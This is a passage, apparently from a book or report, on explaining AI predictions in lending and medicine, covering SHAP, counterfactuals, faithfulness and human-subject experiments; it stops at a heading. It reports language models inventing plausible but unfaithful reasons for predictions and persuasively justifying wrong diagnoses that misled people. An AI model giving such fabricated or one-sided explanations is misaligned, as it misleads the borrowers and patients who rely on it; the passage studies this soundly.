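An applicant earns $5,000 a month, pays $2,000 of that on her debts and has missed two payments. Her debt-to-income ratio is 0.40, so her log-odds are −3.2 + 1.2 + 1.0 = −1, which is a 27% risk of default. The software refuses her because that is above the lender's cut-off of one in six, derived earlier from its costs.

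The average applicant has a debt ratio of 0.30 and 0.4 missed payments, which gives log-odds of −2.1 and a risk of 11%. The refused applicant's log-odds are 1.1 higher. Her missed payments account for 0.5 × (2 − 0.4) = 0.8 of this difference, and her debt ratio accounts for 3 × (0.40 − 0.30) = 0.3. SHAP gives the same shares because this model's log-odds are a weighted sum of its inputs.

Most people would rather read the shares as percentages, but the shares then depend on the order of the swaps. Swapping in her missed payments first raises the risk from 10.9% to 21.4%, or 10.5 percentage points. Swapping them in after her debt raises it from 14.2% to 26.9%, or 12.7 points. SHAP averages the two increases, so missed payments get 11.6 points and debt, averaged the same way, gets 4.4.

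The ranking also depends on whom the software compares her with. Compared with someone who has no debt and no missed payments, her debt adds 1.2 to the log-odds and her missed payments add 1.0, so debt is now the larger cause. Both calculations are correct, so a display that lists her "main reasons" should show whom she is being compared with.

To work out how to get the loan, she needs to know which changes would bring her below the 16.7% cut-off, and she can't learn that from either ranking.

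| Change | New risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One missed payment instead of two | 18.2% | Refuse |
| No missed payments | 11.9% | Approve |
| Debt-to-income ratio of 0.30 | 21.4% | Refuse |
| Debt-to-income ratio of 0.19 | 16.4% | Approve |
| Debt-to-income ratio of 0.36 and one missed payment | 16.5% | Approve |

When she is compared with the average applicant, her missed payments are the largest cause of her refusal, but she cannot undo them. Advice about debt would be more useful, because cutting her debt ratio below about 0.20 would be enough by itself to get her approved. That would still be hard, since she would have to halve her debt payments to about $980 a month. If one of the missed payments will soon be too old to count, she could wait until then and cut her monthly debt payments by only $200. A search that changed one input at a time would miss this option.

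A counterfactual explanation shows what would change the model's prediction, but the same change may not affect the outcome being predicted. If a loan applicant moves an existing loan into her sister's name but keeps paying it herself, her debt ratio falls and the software approves her, although she is no more likely to repay than before. Borrowers who act on this kind of advice need some assurance that the change will really help them, and the lender's refusal notices should provide it.

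The loan officer uses the explanation differently. She cannot change the applicant's debts, but she can check whether the inputs are right. If both missed payments belong to someone else with the same name, the true risk is 12% and the refusal was a mistake.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects how the model produced its prediction, and *plausible* if it makes sense to the reader. Suppose a model detects pneumonia partly from a marker that a hospital's portable X-ray machine leaves in the corner of each image, because staff use that machine for the sickest patients. A heat map that highlighted the corner would be faithful, and it would look so absurd that the radiologist would know not to rely on the prediction. If the heat map highlighted the lungs instead, it would look plausible and hide the model's reliance on the marker.

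The applicant's shares are faithful because anyone can check them against the formula. With a more complex model, developers have to test the explanation. One test is to replace everything the model has learned with random numbers and redraw the heat map. If the map hardly changes, the original cannot have shown what the model learned. Nicolson and colleagues cite research showing that many heat-map methods gave explanations that did not depend on the model.

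Explanations can also vary for the same case. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the same model and data can yield different explanations. This can happen with LIME because it draws its altered copies at random. Different methods can also produce different explanations. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a model that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient will deteriorate. For one patient, two methods each listed the three main factors behind a correct alert. The top factor on one list was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but the other list did not include that sign.

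The clinicians were not very concerned by such differences as long as the alert was accurate. That is reasonable in an interview where every alert was correct, but at the bedside nobody knows yet whether the alert is correct. The match with the alarm also doesn't show which explanation was faithful. The model may have predicted the deterioration from something else, in which case the list that looked wrong was the accurate one.

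Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to someone deciding a single case, who needs to know whether the prediction is right, not how the model arrived at it. They also note that people have not made significantly better decisions with models simple enough to read directly than with approximate explanations of complex ones. But faithfulness matters a great deal to other readers, such as a developer looking for the X-ray marker or a borrower who may spend a year paying down the wrong debt if the explanation is unfaithful.

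### When visible reasons improved loan decisions

The best evidence that attributions can help comes from a field experiment in real lending. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had people evaluate loan applications together with an algorithm. They varied whether evaluators saw limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether evaluators saw the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone, and the size of the gain differed between the four combinations.

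Much of the benefit came from evaluators noticing when the algorithm's recommendation conflicted with the reasons it listed. For example, the software might recommend refusal yet list mostly reassuring factors, such as a steady job and a clean repayment record. These conflicts prompted evaluators to disagree in the right cases. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that showing the reasons made overrides more selective but not much more frequent. Evaluators wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Because the algorithm was already very accurate, the whole gain came from a small number of corrections, and evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

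In a related experiment, explanations helped only when evaluators also had more information about the applicant. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1+1 > 2?*, worked with a large Asian microloan company and varied both the amount of information and whether evaluators saw explanations. Evaluators who had only the extra information or only the explanations did no better than the model alone. When they had both, the default rate fell significantly below the model's, and gaps between men and women shrank. Lu and Zhang suggest that the combination made evaluators think again and connect details that the model had missed. For example, an evaluator who sees that the model marked an applicant down for irregular income can correct for this only if the file also shows that he is a fisherman.

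The two experiments have similar designs and share two authors, so they are weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be. They still suggest a way to choose cases for review. Under the earlier cost calculation, officers reviewed the applications nearest the cut-off. Lu and Zhang instead suggest leaving borderline cases to the machine and having people re-examine applications whose features do not form a consistent pattern. A lender could try both rules on its own loans, for instance by sending officers both the borderline applications and the confident refusals whose main reasons point towards approval.

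### When explanations added little

Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Sonographers usually measure the head and consult a growth chart, so judging by eye was new to them. The participants judged 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They had no help from a model in the first stage, saw a model's estimate in the second, and saw the estimate with an explanation in the third. The explanation showed parts of training images that resembled parts of the new one, so a sonographer could reason that this fetus looked like one of 30 weeks.

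Seeing the model's estimate cut the participants' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding an explanation cut it to 14.3, but the further reduction was not statistically significant. The ten individual changes are consistent with an average effect anywhere between an improvement of about four and a half days and a worsening of almost two. Any improvement could also have come from practice, because the explanations always came last. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so even with explanations the participants did worse on average than if they had copied its estimates.

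Individual results varied widely around the average. Six participants improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images when shown only its estimates and on 98% when shown the explanations too. Another participant's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and they reported that the explanations had made them lose interest in the model's estimates. Age, experience and earlier views of AI did not predict who would benefit. But participants who improved tended to say afterwards that the explanations had helped, so a hospital could reasonably let clinicians switch explanations off after a trial period.

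Marking the relevant part of an image may be more useful to people who are still learning where to look. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports an experiment in which doctors received a diagnosis with or without marks on the X-ray. The marks helped those who were not specialists in the task. All the advice was correct, so the experiment could not show whether the marks would make wrong advice harder to reject.

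An explanation can also increase confidence without making the user more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues gave 27 people visual puzzles that involved inferring the missing panel of a pattern. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then either a heat map or a written explanation, and could change their answer each time.

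| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With the explanation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Confidence should have risen at the second step, when accuracy did, and not at the third. The increase was small, but unjustified confidence is a problem in medicine because a doctor who feels sure is less likely to ask for a second opinion. In a further experiment with 100 people on the same kind of puzzle, showing heat maps, written explanations or probabilities was not significantly better than showing the AI's answer alone. With only 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Written explanations did help in a third experiment, on verbal logic questions, so the result depends on the task.

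*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared four styles of explanation in an online lending experiment: similar cases, feature attributions, rules and counterfactuals. The 288 participants decided whether to approve eight loan requests without AI, with a prediction alone, or with a prediction and one of the explanations. Feature attributions, the most studied style, did not make people more accurate than the other kinds of help did. Counterfactuals raised overall accuracy, even though participants found them harder to understand.

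The counterfactuals seem to have worked by making people more willing to accept correct predictions, and they reduced mental effort on those cases. This helps users who tend to reject good advice, but it is not evidence that counterfactuals help anyone catch the model's mistakes. The result also shows that a lender should not choose an explanation style by asking people which they find clearest. Preferences also depend on the outcome. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), people who judged explanations on behalf of an imaginary applicant preferred a ranking of factors to a counterfactual after an approval, but had no significant preference after a refusal.

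### Whether explanations work by making errors easier to find

Fok and Weld offer a theory that would account for these mixed results: an explanation helps a person and an AI together do better than either alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Their table of earlier research covers 29 comparisons. In the five where they judged that the explanation made verification possible, people with the AI did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing just the AI's answer and confidence score produced the same success.

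The pattern is striking, but the results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, so a doubtful case could have ended up in whichever group suited the theory. The five successes came from trivia questions, questions about texts, and mazes, where a reader can check an answer on the spot. The studies of sepsis treatment, fraud and loans were all among the failures.

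Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested a version of the theory in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to identify which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

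People seem to check a prediction when checking is worth the effort. Highlighting the suggested route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve unaided, but not in small or medium ones, although the researchers had expected a benefit in medium mazes too. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information as the highlighted line but were tedious to follow, and people who received them relied on wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation. When the software coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. In another experiment, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct one instead of one cent.

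The same reasoning applies to the refused applicant whose file contained a stranger's missed payments. Once an officer corrects the file, approving her is worth about $285 more to the lender, on average, than refusing her. If searching a whole file for such a mistake costs $30, the search is worthwhile only when more than about one in ten refused files contains one. If an explanation points the officer to the payment record and checking it costs $5, the check breaks even when one refused file in 57 contains a mistake.

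No explanation can show whether an applicant with a correct file will repay. Loan defaults and many diagnoses can't be checked when the prediction is made, as a path through the maze can be checked against its walls, because the truth appears later or not at all. In these cases an explanation can reveal only certain kinds of error, such as a false input, an out-of-date blood test or reasons that contradict the recommendation. The microloan results fit this, since the evaluators could not verify repayment but could see that the algorithm's reasons did not make sense. The sonographers had no such clue, because a resemblance between two patches of skull does not show that the estimated age is wrong.

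Two findings limit the theory further. First, explanations can raise accuracy by persuasion alone, as the counterfactuals apparently did for loans. Like exaggerated confidence, such explanations also make wrong advice more convincing. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, found both effects in medical students who read explanations from a language model. The students' accuracy rose by 4.3 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.6 when it was wrong. Second, an aid that makes checking faster can also make it less accurate. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged an AI's answers faster with either source passages or a language model's explanation, but only the explanation made them miss more errors.

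A hospital choosing an explanation can ask what errors it would help a doctor find. For a sepsis alert, the most useful explanation may be a plain list of the main inputs with their values and times. If the list includes a blood pressure of 60 that a nurse recorded while the cuff was slipping off, the doctor can quickly discount the alert. A chart of 20 coloured bars without the values would make that error harder to find.

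### When people avoid the explanation

An explanation that exposes a fault helps only if the user chooses to look at it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested this with people who acted as loan officers for a real American lender. There were 2,512 participants, recruited online (Rand, 2026, *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*). They considered pairs of unemployed borrowers who each wanted $10,000. In each pair, the AI gave one borrower a default risk below 10% and the other a risk above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and approve both. Before deciding, they chose whether to see the AI's prediction and whether to see the reasons for it.

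Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants asked for the prediction but only about 45% asked for the explanation. Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received $1 only if the borrower repaid. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to seek the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

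The gap in how often participants skipped explanations was largest when they knew that the explanation might involve race and gender, and it almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. Chan concludes that people avoided learning something that would have made the profitable choice uncomfortable. If people paid for repayment had skipped explanations only because the scores already identified the safer borrower, they should have skipped every kind equally. Participants who did learn that the AI had counted race and gender against a borrower were 7.4 points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally.

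The participants were members of the public making decisions for small bonuses, so trained, supervised loan officers may behave differently. But the incentive is common, since lenders often judge officers by how their loans perform.

A second experiment found that people also undervalue explanations for a reason unrelated to conscience. Participants saw a loan that the AI had labelled high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years, and stated how much they would pay to learn whether that was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable. If the employment gap was the reason, they could now give the label less weight, and if it was not, the new information gave them no reason to doubt it. Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%.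 It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers guided participants through this reasoning.

Doctors and loan officers often know something about the person that the model may have gotten wrong. An explanation of the prediction is the only way for them to find out whether that knowledge should change the decision, though they may feel they need it less. A lender should therefore show the main inputs on the same screen as the score, so that officers do not have to ask for them. It should also have someone whose pay does not depend on repayment check how the model treats race and gender.

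## Using explanations written by language models

A list of inputs and values is quick to check, but it means little to a borrower who does not know what a debt-to-income ratio is. A language model can turn the list into plain sentences and adapt them to the reader. But it can write equally fluent sentences when it has no information about how the prediction was made, and readers cannot easily tell the difference.

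### What a language model can know about a prediction

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given all the text so far. It can therefore report the real reasons for another model's prediction only if someone has supplied them. For example, the formula that estimated the refused applicant's default risk in the previous section used only her debts and her missed payments. If the lender's software passes on how much each contributed to the estimate, the language model can correctly write "your missed payments raised the estimate most, followed by your debts".

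If the software gives the language model only her file and the word "refused", the explanation will be a guess. Suppose the file also shows that she started her job five months ago. Lenders often refuse people for a short employment history, so the language model is likely to give this as the reason. That explanation would be false, because the formula does not use employment.

A language model that makes the prediction itself has a similar problem. When a doctor asks why it chose pneumonia, it writes a new passage that fits the case, the question and its earlier answer, but the passage need not describe the calculations that produced that answer. Asking the model to reason before it answers helps somewhat, because it then produces the diagnosis from text that includes the written steps. But the steps can still leave out something that influenced the diagnosis, such as a condition the doctor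 mentioned in her question.

### Copying the reasons and guessing them

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared copying with guessing when language models explain credit predictions, in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*. They trained two models to predict default from 24 inputs, using 39,239 loans from the American lender LendingClub. One was a logistic regression and the other was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. For 500 loans per model, the researchers ranked the inputs by how much each contributed, using the regression's coefficients or SHAP. They then asked three language models for the ranking.

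When the prompt included the ranking, the language models copied it with one error in 3,000 outputs, which changed delinquencies "in past 2 years" to "in past 2 months". In a second test, the language models were given the borrower's details and the predicted probability, and had to name the four most important inputs themselves. The table shows the average share of their four choices that matched the calculated top four.

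| Language model | Logistic regression | Logistic regression, after two examples | XGBoost | XGBoost, after two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would match 17% on average, so three of the six results without examples were worse than chance. Geng and colleagues suggest that the language models relied on general ideas about what makes a borrower risky, and a particular lender's model may weigh the inputs quite differently. Newer language models may guess better, but they would still be guessing, because the borrower's file does not contain the weights of the lender's model.

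The near-perfect copying is weaker evidence than it looks, because the language models only had to return a list of names in the same order. If they had written a paragraph, they could have got the direction of an effect wrong or added a cause of their own. A lender that wants paragraphs has to check for those errors separately.

### How written explanations affected the public

An explanation that does not report the real cause of a prediction could still be useful if it helped people notice when the prediction was wrong. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested this in two experiments, one with the public and one with doctors.

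In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the marks in 12 photographs were melanomas or harmless moles. An image classifier gave a prediction for every photograph and was right on ten of the 12. Each person saw the prediction and its confidence either alone or with one kind of explanation: a heat map, similar images or a few written reasons.

GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote the reasons. It received the photograph, the classifier's diagnosis, and an instruction to explain the reason for that diagnosis in short bullet points and add nothing else. It had no access to the classifier's workings. It received the same instruction when the diagnosis was wrong, so its explanations always supported the classifier's answer. The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed with each kind of help.

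| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) repeats the published version's figures for written explanations and for the wrong predictions shown without an explanation.

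On average, people did best with written reasons, because the AI was usually right. Over 1,000 photographs at the same accuracy, adding reasons to the prediction would produce about 40 more correct answers where the AI is right and 11 fewer where it is wrong. The reasons would do more harm than good if the errors they added were nearly four times as harmful as those they prevented, or if the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. With moles, the added errors may well be that harmful. Most of the benefit of AI help came from recognising harmless moles, which saves people worry and a visit to the doctor, whereas a wrong explanation could lead someone to ignore a melanoma.

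The evidence that written reasons do more harm than a bare prediction is weaker than it looks in the table. After adjustment for differences between participants, written reasons lowered accuracy on wrong predictions by 4.8 points more than a bare prediction did (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3), and each person saw only two wrong predictions. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of help. But Khanna and colleagues found similar gains and losses among medical students, which makes the pattern more credible.

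Xu and colleagues suggest that written reasons persuade because they are easy to absorb. Readers have to interpret a heat map and compare similar images themselves, whereas a paragraph connects what they see to a conclusion. Reading the words "irregular border" may also lead them to see one. When the AI was right, written reasons had the clearest advantage over heat maps and similar images among explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor, so people were not responding only to good arguments.

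GPT-4V rarely invented features, so checking the text for false statements would not have solved the problem. It more often cited warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the classifier had labelled an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. An accurate observation can still mislead a reader who sees none of the evidence against the label. The prompt made this more likely because it did not allow doubts or contrary evidence, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to a more balanced text.

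### What the physicians' results show

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task, typing up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time raised this by 21.5 points, while its wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians can resist an AI's errors because they check explanations against their own knowledge.

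The result is weak support for that conclusion, because physicians who score 11.5% would miss most of the diagnoses anyway, and accepting a wrong prediction cannot lower their score on those. The researchers also counted participants as "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong, which includes physicians who ignored the AI and made their own mistakes. A hospital should give more weight to the review by Jackson and colleagues, in which wrong advice usually made clinicians do worse.

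The physicians also made limited use of correct advice. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, far below the AI's own accuracy. One of their three diagnoses was right about 60% of the time, so they often listed the AI's correct suggestion second or third, or left it out.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's account from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction. On average, physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with written reasons as well. This difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with written reasons to 4.4 points better. Digital Health Insights notes that the published version does not treat the difference as significant. The experiment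 gives no sign that written reasons made physicians more accurate, but it does not establish that they did harm.

Written reasons seemed to help physicians judge how confident to be. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI.

Xu and colleagues did not reproduce another widely repeated finding, that people do worse when they see the AI's answer first. They randomly assigned participants either to answer before seeing the prediction or to see it from the start. Those who saw it from the start then reconsidered each case with the prediction hidden, so everyone answered twice. Final accuracy differed between the groups by only half a point among the public and two points among physicians, and neither difference was significant.

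Nevertheless, according to the preprint's summary, seeing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes when the suggestion was wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, also reports that clinicians deferred noticeably more when they saw the suggestion first. This claim is based on the share of participants who were deferential. Among the public, that share was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI came first, but the increase was not significant after adjustment. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in those who saw written reasons. With 153 physicians in eight groups, that is a difference of three or four people. The experiment therefore does not establish whether order affects decisions. The next section covers the other evidence.

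Specialists may get more from explanations than general physicians do. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with both predictions and explanations. With explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

### When step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists

The format of a written explanation may matter as much as whether there is one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed the same 20 cases. The cases came from a series of diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each included a short history and at least one scan. Some radiologists worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's response to one of three prompts, which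 asked it to diagnose the patient, to list and explain possible diagnoses, or to diagnose the patient and explain step by step.

| Format | Average length | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% interval) | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 209 words | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
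| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Only step-by-step reasoning significantly improved radiologists' performance compared with working without AI. It also did better than the plain answer by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists being able to check the reasoning and reject it when it was flawed.

The study's data only partly support that explanation. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses far less often than those who saw a list, but about as often as those who saw a plain answer. They also did not seem put off by faulty reasoning, since they agreed with correct diagnoses 94% of the time when the reasoning contained errors and 91% of the time when it did not. If they had been checking the steps, they should have agreed less often when the reasoning contained errors.

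A simpler explanation is that the step-by-step prompt produced better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases with it and on 15 with the plain prompt, and one extra case could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. The step-by-step format kept its advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but it had no significant advantage on the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. The experiment supports asking a language model to reason step by step, but it does not separate the benefit of reading the reasoning from the benefit of a better answer.

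The list's failure is easier to interpret. Radiologists shown five possible diagnoses usually accepted the first when it was wrong, even though doctors are trained to consider several and the list seemed likely to help them do so. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list seems complete, which stops doctors from thinking of other possibilities. Hospitals that use prediction sets should check for the same effect. No group was as accurate as GPT-4 alone, so the radiologists would have done better on these cases by copying its answers. However, the cases were published puzzles, and the radiologists could not examine the patient or order another test.

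### When the public talks to a chatbot

In a conversation, the user also has to supply the facts and tell good advice from bad. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well 1,298 UK adults could do this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who develops a severe headache on a night out. They named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

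When given the full scenarios directly, the language models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases. Participants then included one in their final answers less than 35% of the time. The rate therefore fell more when people chose from the advice than when they described the symptoms.

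People had good reason to find it hard to choose among the models' suggestions, which averaged 2.2 conditions per conversation and were only 34% correct. Participants' final lists were 39% correct, barely better than the suggestions they had chosen from. The researchers also read 30 conversations closely. The opening message left out important information in 16 of them, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. In another case, two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

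People who used their normal methods had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that chatbot users had. All groups were about equally likely to choose the right course of action. Around 43% did so, compared with an average of 56% for the models alone. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), Rebecca Payne, the study's lead doctor, warns that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". The conversation about the headache supports her, but the experiment does not show that chatbots led people to worse decisions about care than an internet search did.

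Newer models have replaced the three in the study, and they may produce better questions. The participants were also acting out written scenarios, and people with real symptoms may describe them better or worse. But the models' high scores when tested without users did not predict how well people would do with them, so a hospital cannot assume that people will do well with a newer model because it scores higher on its own.

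### What to write, for whom, and when to write nothing

An institution should first decide which model makes the prediction, since a model that produces good explanations may be the less accurate one. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, the dermatologist Magnus Lynch (2026) tested two leading language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on images of 200 biopsied skin lesions. Each diagnosed 42% correctly. An image classifier with a 2015 design, which Lynch had trained further on skin images, diagnosed 62% correctly. Both language models misclassified a melanoma on an ear as a harmless growth and advised that the patient could be discharged. This was one small test on difficult lesions, but it supports leaving such predictions to a specialised model and using the language model only to word the explanation.

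When a language model explains a prediction to a loan officer, it should receive the calculated contributions and the input values, with an instruction to use nothing else. Before the officer sees the text, software can check that every input it names is among the main contributors, that each number matches the file, and that the direction of each effect is stated correctly. If the text would be much the same for every applicant, fixed sentences with blanks for the values are safer, because they cannot introduce a new reason. A language model is more useful when an officer wants to ask a follow-up question, such as whether the predictive model counted a missed payment that the bank has since corrected. The answer should come from the same calculated data.

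Clinicians need shorter text, and the most useful part may be the evidence against the prediction. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians use language models on complex cases. The clinicians tended to scan the output for one detail that confirmed what they already thought, then move on. A sepsis alert could counter this habit by opening with the finding that least fits sepsis: "Lactate is normal. The alert rests mainly on a heart rate of 128, recorded 50 minutes ago." The clinicians also disliked probabilistic language and preferred reasoning in visual form, so the screen should show the probability separately instead of expressing it as "likely" or "possibly" in a sentence. They engaged more deeply when they had to write the model a formal clinical note, as they would for a specialist. Writing the note may also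 help ensure the model receives the whole case.

Patients and the public can rarely check a medical argument, so text for them should help them decide what to do next rather than defend the diagnosis. According to Columbia DBMI, Xu recommends that health AI help people arrive at an appointment knowing what they noticed, what remains uncertain and what they want to ask. A mole-checking app might display: "This photo cannot rule out skin cancer. If the mole is new, growing or bleeding, show it to a doctor." A chatbot should also ask for the facts it needs, because people in Bean and colleagues' study often did not know which symptoms to mention. None of these experiments tested this kind of wording, so a hospital should try it with patients before relying on it.

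The institution should show no written reasons when it has no calculated reasons, because the text would be a guess about the model or an argument for its answer. It should also omit written reasons when readers cannot check them and a wrong prediction could do serious harm, unless a test shows that those readers catch more errors with the text than without it. When the model withholds its prediction, the software should not let a language model give its own diagnosis instead. The software need only display a plain message that it has no reliable answer, with the name of the person who will review the case.

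## Arranging the order of work so that people check the model

A user who has already examined a case can more easily notice when a fluent explanation is wrong. An institution can influence whether users examine the case first by choosing when the prediction appears. The table shows four arrangements for a doctor reading a chest X-ray.

| Arrangement | What the doctor does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
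| User first | Records a diagnosis, sees the model's, then keeps or changes her own | She takes longer and may cling to her first answer |
| Model first | Sees the model's diagnosis before she reads the scan | She starts from the model's answer and adjusts too little |
| On request | Reads the scan and opens the prediction if she wants it | She does not ask when she is confident and wrong |
| Model as critic | Records a diagnosis with her reasons, and the model comments on them | The model agrees with her too readily |

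An institution can have people routinely accept a model's high-confidence predictions but solve the other cases themselves before looking at its advice. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) describes users who work this way.

### How strongly the first answer pulls

*Anchoring* is people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a figure they have already seen. A doctor who reads "pneumonia, 85%" before opening the scan may start from 85% and adjust too little when the lungs look clear. In a study with 312 people, *Bias by Necessity* (2026) compared showing an anchor before the relevant information with showing it afterward. On average, estimates were 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first, and 68% when it came second. With an anchor of 10 and a true value of 50, those averages give estimates of about 30 and 37.

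*When is using AI the rational choice?* treats anchoring as a weighted average. If the model's probability is $m$, the user's own estimate would have been $u$, and the anchor has weight $w$, her final estimate is

$$w\,m + (1-w)\,u.$$

With $m$ = 85%, $u$ = 25% and $w$ = 0.5, she ends up at 55%. This helps her if the model is right and harms her if it is wrong. The paper argues that the mixture will on average be better than either estimate alone, but this depends on the two estimates having different errors and on the weight reflecting how accurate each one is.

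Seeing a wrong suggestion before making a judgment can make clinicians much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it cannot show how much it would have helped if the radiologists had judged each mammogram before seeing the suggestion.

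There is less evidence that order matters in practice. Order had no significant effect on accuracy in the dermatology experiments in the previous section. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations, some of which a chatbot had helped to prepare. A classifier could barely distinguish doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help, and the diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly between the two groups. The doctors evidently did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but the results would have been the same if they had ignored it.

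### What a first judgment reveals

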